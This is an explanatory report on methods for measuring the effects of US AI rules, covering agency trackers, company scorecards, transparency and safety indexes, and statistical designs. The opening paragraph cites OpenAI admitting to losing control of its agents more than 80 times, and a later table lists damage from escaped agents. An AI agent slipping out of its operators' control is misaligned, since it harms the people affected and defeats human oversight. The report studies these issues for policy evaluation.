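California's choices over the next year will affect how much anyone can learn from SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, whose writers include people now at Cal OES and Anthropic, lists among the open questions which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It also says the state will have to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. The first annual summary from Cal OES, due in 2027, will show how much reporting still needs to improve. If it records few or no incidents for 2026, the most likely explanation is the law's narrow definition of an incident, because OpenAI alone has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

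## How the effects have been measured and how far they can be attributed

California will not publish its first incident summary until 2027, so anyone measuring the effects of American AI rules must rely mostly on other public documents. Researchers have used these to check whether agencies carried out President Biden's instructions and to grade companies on their openness and safety practices. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what developers would have done without a federal measure.

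### Tracking what agencies did

By Stanford University's count, Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained 150 requirements for federal agencies. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and two partner groups tracked them in a public spreadsheet, with separate columns for what the White House said about each requirement, what the responsible agency said, and what outsiders could verify.

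Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) sets out the coding rules. The researchers marked a requirement "implemented" if they found enough public evidence besides the White House's own fact sheet, and "not verifiably implemented" if they found nothing conclusive. They used "in progress" for work that was partly done, unclear or meant to continue indefinitely.

The White House said that agencies had completed all 21 requirements due in the first 90 days. The researchers confirmed that 11 were complete, classified eight as in progress and could not verify two. They reported a 90% success rate, which counts the eight requirements in progress as successes. The rate is 52% if only the 11 confirmed requirements are counted.

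The White House said the requirements for AI developers and cluster owners to report to the Commerce Department had been implemented. Stanford HAI coded them as in progress because the department had not said which companies had to report, and because officials were required to keep collecting and evaluating information. The evidence was weakest for clusters, which Commerce Secretary Raimondo had not explicitly mentioned when she announced the survey. The cautious coding looks right in hindsight, since BIS later described only one round of questions. The researchers last updated the statuses in June 2024 and closed the tracker after Trump revoked the executive order.

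A tracker like this can show that an agency has claimed work it has not done, but it measures what agencies do, so a requirement can be listed as complete even if no developer has changed anything. The entry for the reporting duty would be the same whether Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, delayed its release after filing its report or ignored its red team's findings.

### Scoring companies on their promises

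*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies that signed the eight commitments of 2023, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has an insider threat programme, and judges each from public documents available by the end of 2024.

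The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies each got at most two of the three points, so the average can't be above 20.8%.

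Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 76% of them. If they had awarded points at random at the same overall rate, they would have agreed on about half, so the scores depend a fair amount on judgement.

Some points were also easy to get. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, several of them because they make no models that produce audio or images. All 16 companies got a point for taking part in an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, so Meta earned its point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

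The study measures how far companies' published practices match their promises. It cannot show that the promises changed those practices, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. The researchers' automated search also covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it did before making the promise.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. These results suggest that the White House had mostly recruited companies that were already doing much of what it wanted.

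### Transparency scores, 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. It has had three editions:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Main change in method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | First edition, based on public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted their own reports |
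| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | New indicators; researchers gathered the information on six companies |

The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index came out the same month as Biden's order. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Amazon's Titan Text had the lowest score, 12.

The averages rose while Biden's order was in force and fell after Trump revoked it, as they would if the order had made companies more open, but the researchers changed their method both times. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) says that in 2024 companies used their reports to disclose things they had never published, covering 16.6 indicators on average. Without those disclosures, the 2024 average would have been about 41, close to the 2023 figure. The 2025 edition replaced many indicators, and Stanford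 HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions readers to keep that in mind when interpreting the fall in the average.

Some of the decline was real. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, although both companies submitted reports in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025. The 2024 figure was less than 1% of Biden's threshold, so the end of the federal reporting requirement cannot explain the change.

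The 2024 edition is fairly good evidence that outside pressure can change what companies disclose. Researchers asked for specific information, and every company they had also scored in 2023 published something new in response. Some companies set up internal processes to prepare the reports. These disclosures are easier to attribute to the index than anything is to Biden's order, because the companies made them in documents written for the index.

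The index measures openness, which is only part of safety. IBM scored 95 by answering almost every question, including those about the resources used in training. A company with dangerous models and thorough documentation could also score well.

### Safety grades, 2024 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that commented on BIS's draft rule, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on safety. In the first edition, Anthropic got a C, four other companies got D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to IEEE Spectrum as quoted in the forum post *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. A year later, Kulp (2025) reported in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI received some of the worst possible grades on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control.

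The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition. It uses 37 indicators, 35 of them carried over from the winter edition. Seven reviewers graded companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the results:

| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
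| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell 0.02 points short of a second C+. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the panel gained a member between the two editions. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

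xAI's fall from D to F is also hard to interpret. The company did not answer the institute's survey, which it had done before, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Its grade would therefore probably have fallen even if its safety practices had not changed. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download, told AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing them, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

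The July 2026 grades cannot measure the effect of President Trump's order on frontier models, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, the day after he signed it. They cover California's SB 53, which took effect after the winter edition. The institute found that five developers had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as state and European deadlines approached, and that four had weakened their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. That is a fair reading of the pledges, but the overall grades average too many practices to show whether any particular law helped.

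### Practices that public documents miss

Suppose Larkfield strengthened the protection of its model weights in January 2024 because it had to describe that protection to BIS. The improvement would be a direct effect of the order. But Larkfield would have good security reasons not to publish it, and BIS could not publish it, so Larkfield would get no points for it in the commitments study or the 2025 transparency index. A rival with weaker protection might score better by describing it confidently on its website.

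The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official statements are true. It does not try to assess spending on weight security, because companies rarely disclose it.

The bias is especially bad for mandatory reports. In the White House commitments study, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because their voluntary testing agreements were public. Google and Meta may well have answered BIS's mandatory survey, but they got no point because no public document confirmed that they had.

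Combining the three Stanford-linked projects (the tracker, the commitments study and the transparency index) does not solve this problem, because all three relied mainly on what governments and companies chose to disclose. They also share a researcher, Kevin Klyman of Stanford.

### Comparing covered and uncovered companies

The simplest way to estimate a rule's effect is to compare practices before and after it. Suppose the companies covered by a reporting rule ran an average of four kinds of dangerous-capability test per model before the rule and nine afterwards. This comparison would attribute all five additional kinds to the rule, including any that developers would have added anyway.

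*Difference-in-differences* uses the trend among uncovered companies to estimate how covered companies would have changed without the rule. If covered companies added five tests while uncovered companies went from two to five, an increase of three, the estimated effect is 5 − 3 = 2 tests.

This estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. If the covered companies would have added five tests anyway, because their models were improving faster, the true effect is zero.

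No published study seems to have used this method on a federal AI measure. An outsider could not have used it properly for the reporting duty, because BIS never named the companies it surveyed. Guessing which companies belonged in each group from estimates of their training compute would have been unreliable for those near the threshold.

Even with the list, there would be very few companies to compare. Suppose an evaluator has three covered and three uncovered companies, and ranks all six by how many tests they added. If the rule had no effect and coverage were random, any three of the six companies would be equally likely to be the covered ones. The number of possible groups is

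(6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 20.

Only one of the 20 possible assignments puts the three companies with the largest increases in the covered group. The smallest possible one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the rule by chance, is therefore 1/20, or 0.05. That just meets the usual standard for statistical significance, and only if every covered company added more tests than every uncovered one. If the company with the third-largest increase is uncovered and the one with the fourth-largest is covered, the p-value doubles to 0.10. With six companies, a two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that the rule reduced testing, cannot give a p-value below 0.10.

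With six covered and six uncovered companies, there are 924 ways to choose which six are covered, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/924, or about 0.001. The result can then be statistically significant even if a few companies don't fit the expected pattern. But it would be hard to find six American companies above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and six below it that are similar enough to compare.

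The small sample also makes real effects easy to miss. Suppose a rule raises every covered company's result by one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies differ. If those differences follow a normal distribution, an evaluator with three companies in each group would reach a p-value of 0.05 only about 26% of the time. An effect twice as large would be detected about 62% of the time. Even if the rule had no effect, someone who tried 30 measures would expect one or two to reach 0.05 by chance, so a single significant result would be weak evidence of an effect.

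Counting models instead of companies would make the sample look larger without adding much information. The rule applies to companies, and ten models from OpenAI share the same managers, safety staff and legal advice. An evaluator who treated them as ten independent cases would get a p-value that is much too small.

Coverage was not random, because a compute threshold applies to the companies that spend the most, which also have the largest safety teams and get the most attention from journalists and regulators. In the commitments study, the Frontier Model Forum's six members averaged 74% and the other ten signatories 41%. Similar gaps probably existed between covered and uncovered developers before the reporting duty began. A p-value of 0.001 would therefore be strong evidence that the groups changed differently, but it would not show that the rule caused the difference.

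Uncovered companies can also respond to a rule. Osier, Larkfield's rival, might copy Larkfield's new tests or prepare for the day its own runs pass the threshold. That would shrink the gap between covered and uncovered companies and make the rule look less effective than it was. The bunching test, which looks for training runs that stop just short of a threshold, doesn't require a comparison with uncovered companies, but it is limited by the same shortage of cases.

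### Share prices and interviews

An *event study* estimates how investors reacted to news. The analyst predicts a share's return from its usual relationship with the market and subtracts this prediction from the actual return to get the *abnormal return*. For example, a share that usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market would be predicted to fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%. If it falls 3% instead, the abnormal return is −1.8%. The analyst then adds up the abnormal returns over the few days around the event.

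There seems to be no event study of Biden's executive order. The closest studies cover other events or several policies together. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that the gap in returns between shares that are sensitive to AI news and those that are not is larger around releases of major AI models. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) measures daily news about four kinds of AI risk and tests whether companies' exposure to it affects their returns, with clearly different results for the four. Policy news caused most of the peaks in coverage, including news of American executive orders, the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary commitments. Because the measure combines all this news, it cannot show how investors valued Biden's order.

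Even a dedicated study of share prices would probably find no effect from the reporting duty. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when Biden signed the order or when Trump revoked it. Google and Microsoft did, but BIS's estimates implied that reporting would cost each company about $100,000 a year. A company worth $1 trillion whose shares move 1.5% on an ordinary day gains or loses $15 billion, which would hide the effect of so small a cost.

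The Commerce Department's export-control letter to Anthropic in June 2026 would be a better subject for a study of share prices, because it was a surprise and arrived after the markets had closed on a Friday. An analyst could examine how the shares of Amazon and Google, which had invested in Anthropic, moved the following Monday. From this the analyst could estimate how investors thought the letter affected profits, but not whether it improved safety.

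Interviews could reveal more about why companies act as they do. In 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments what they had done to meet each one, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the article found more evidence of technical measures, such as red-teaming, than of information sharing. The Future of Life Institute sent a questionnaire to nine developers in April 2026 and received five replies. The questionnaire has four sections, on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use and safety practices, and none is about the influence of government rules.

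No published study seems to have systematically interviewed developers' staff about the effects of a federal measure. One could be modelled on Kogen's 2024 study of an older scorecard, the Corporate Accountability Index, which grades technology and telecoms companies on users' rights. Kogen combined internal documents from the organisation behind the index with interviews at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the scorecard had helped social movements.

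An interviewer studying Biden's order could ask a former safety manager at Larkfield to name a decision that changed after BIS's survey arrived, and then look for emails or meeting notes from that week. Without such records, the interviews would be weak evidence, because managers have reason to credit a rule when they want the government's goodwill and to dismiss it when they are lobbying against the next one. Confidentiality agreements may also stop the best-informed people from talking.

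### The revocation as a natural experiment

Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the reporting duty for every developer at once, for reasons unrelated to any one company's safety record, so any practice that the order had been causing should have declined afterwards. The table sets out what the order required and what happened:

| Practice | What Biden's order required | After 20 January 2025 |
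|---|---|---|
| Reporting training plans, protections and test results to the Commerce Department | Yes, on an ongoing basis | No further survey announced; the draft quarterly rule lapsed |
| Protecting model weights | A description of the protection | No public record of whether it changed |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Results of any tests already run | Leading developers kept publishing results |
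| Letting federal staff test models | Nothing from developers | Continued and grew |
| Publishing system cards | Nothing | Continued, with some long delays |
| Publishing a safety framework | Nothing | Meta and xAI published their first in February 2025 |

The clearest lapse is in reporting, which would have ended whatever developers wanted because BIS stopped asking for reports. The practices that outsiders can see mostly continued, but the order had not required them, so their survival is weak evidence about whether the order was needed for what it did require.

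Leading developers kept testing their models after January 2025, though they had less federal reason to do so. This counts against the claim that they tested mainly to satisfy Biden's order.

The late system cards for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 are weak evidence that ending the reporting duty changed companies' behavior, because Biden's order had never required public cards. Google had promised to report publicly on its models' safety in the 2023 commitments, which remained in place after Trump revoked the order, and xAI had never signed them. The new political climate may have made companies less worried about publishing late, but that would be an effect of the change of president more than of the end of the reporting duty.

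Other things changed in the same few weeks. On the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched leading American ones on many tests, and American companies came under pressure to release models faster. The next day Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The Seoul deadline for publishing safety frameworks also fell in February. That probably explains why two companies published their first frameworks within weeks of the revocation, even though the end of a federal duty should, if anything, have discouraged them.

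The period without other binding rules was also short. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a little over six months after the revocation, and Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September. A developer might have kept a practice through the spring because it expected to need it again by the summer. After August, it might have kept the practice only to comply with European law.

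Companies expected Trump to revoke the reporting duty, so any that wanted to drop a practice could have started winding it down in the autumn of 2024. Comparing December 2024 with February 2025 would then miss part of the change. The duty had also probably amounted to a single survey a year earlier, so the revocation ended very little that companies were still doing. It would have been a more informative natural experiment after years of quarterly reports, when an evaluator could see which teams, tests and records companies kept once reporting was no longer required.

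### The data an evaluator would need

A convincing study would need to know which companies each measure covered and what they did before and after it. It would also need comparable information on companies it did not cover. Most of these data exist, but few are public:

| Data | Who holds them | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Companies BIS surveyed in January 2024, and their answers | BIS | Nothing so far; the law allows a summary |
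| Compute and dates of each training run, including runs that were cancelled or cut short | Developers; cloud companies for rented machines | Estimates and a few company figures |
| Results of tests before release, with the dates of fixes | Developers, CAISI, UK AISI | Company accounts and a few government reports |
| Drafts, emails and minutes on why a release or safeguard changed | Developers | What emerges from lawsuits, investigations and former employees |
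| Incidents | Developers, Cal OES, the European Commission, California's attorney general | Company disclosures and court filings; a state summary from 2027 |
| Damage from misuse or escaped agents | Victims, their insurers and law enforcement | Scattered reports |
| Comparable records from companies below the threshold | Those companies | Very little |

BIS could make the survey useful without breaking confidentiality by letting vetted researchers analyse the answers in a secure room, as the Census Bureau does with confidential business records. It would have to check whether the Defense Production Act permits this. The researchers could at least report how many companies said they had tested for each danger. With so few respondents, they would have to suppress any figure that identified a company.

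Other sources of evidence may soon appear. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the administration's Super Intelligence Force has told one official, Emil Michael, to set up ways of reporting incidents. If reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports could mean more incidents or more willingness to admit them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support mandatory incident reports to Congress. OpenAI is also allowing some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. If their access includes meetings and internal messages, they could record managers' reasons for a decision at the time, rather than asking managers to recall them two years later.

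Even all of this would leave out the companies that a measure does not cover. A developer below the threshold files no report and may have no government tester or embedded evaluator. To make it possible to estimate the effect of a new federal rule, Congress or the Commerce Department would have to start collecting a few basic figures from a wider group of companies before the rule takes effect, such as the number of tests run, release dates and the number of safety staff. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would not require such figures from companies below its threshold.
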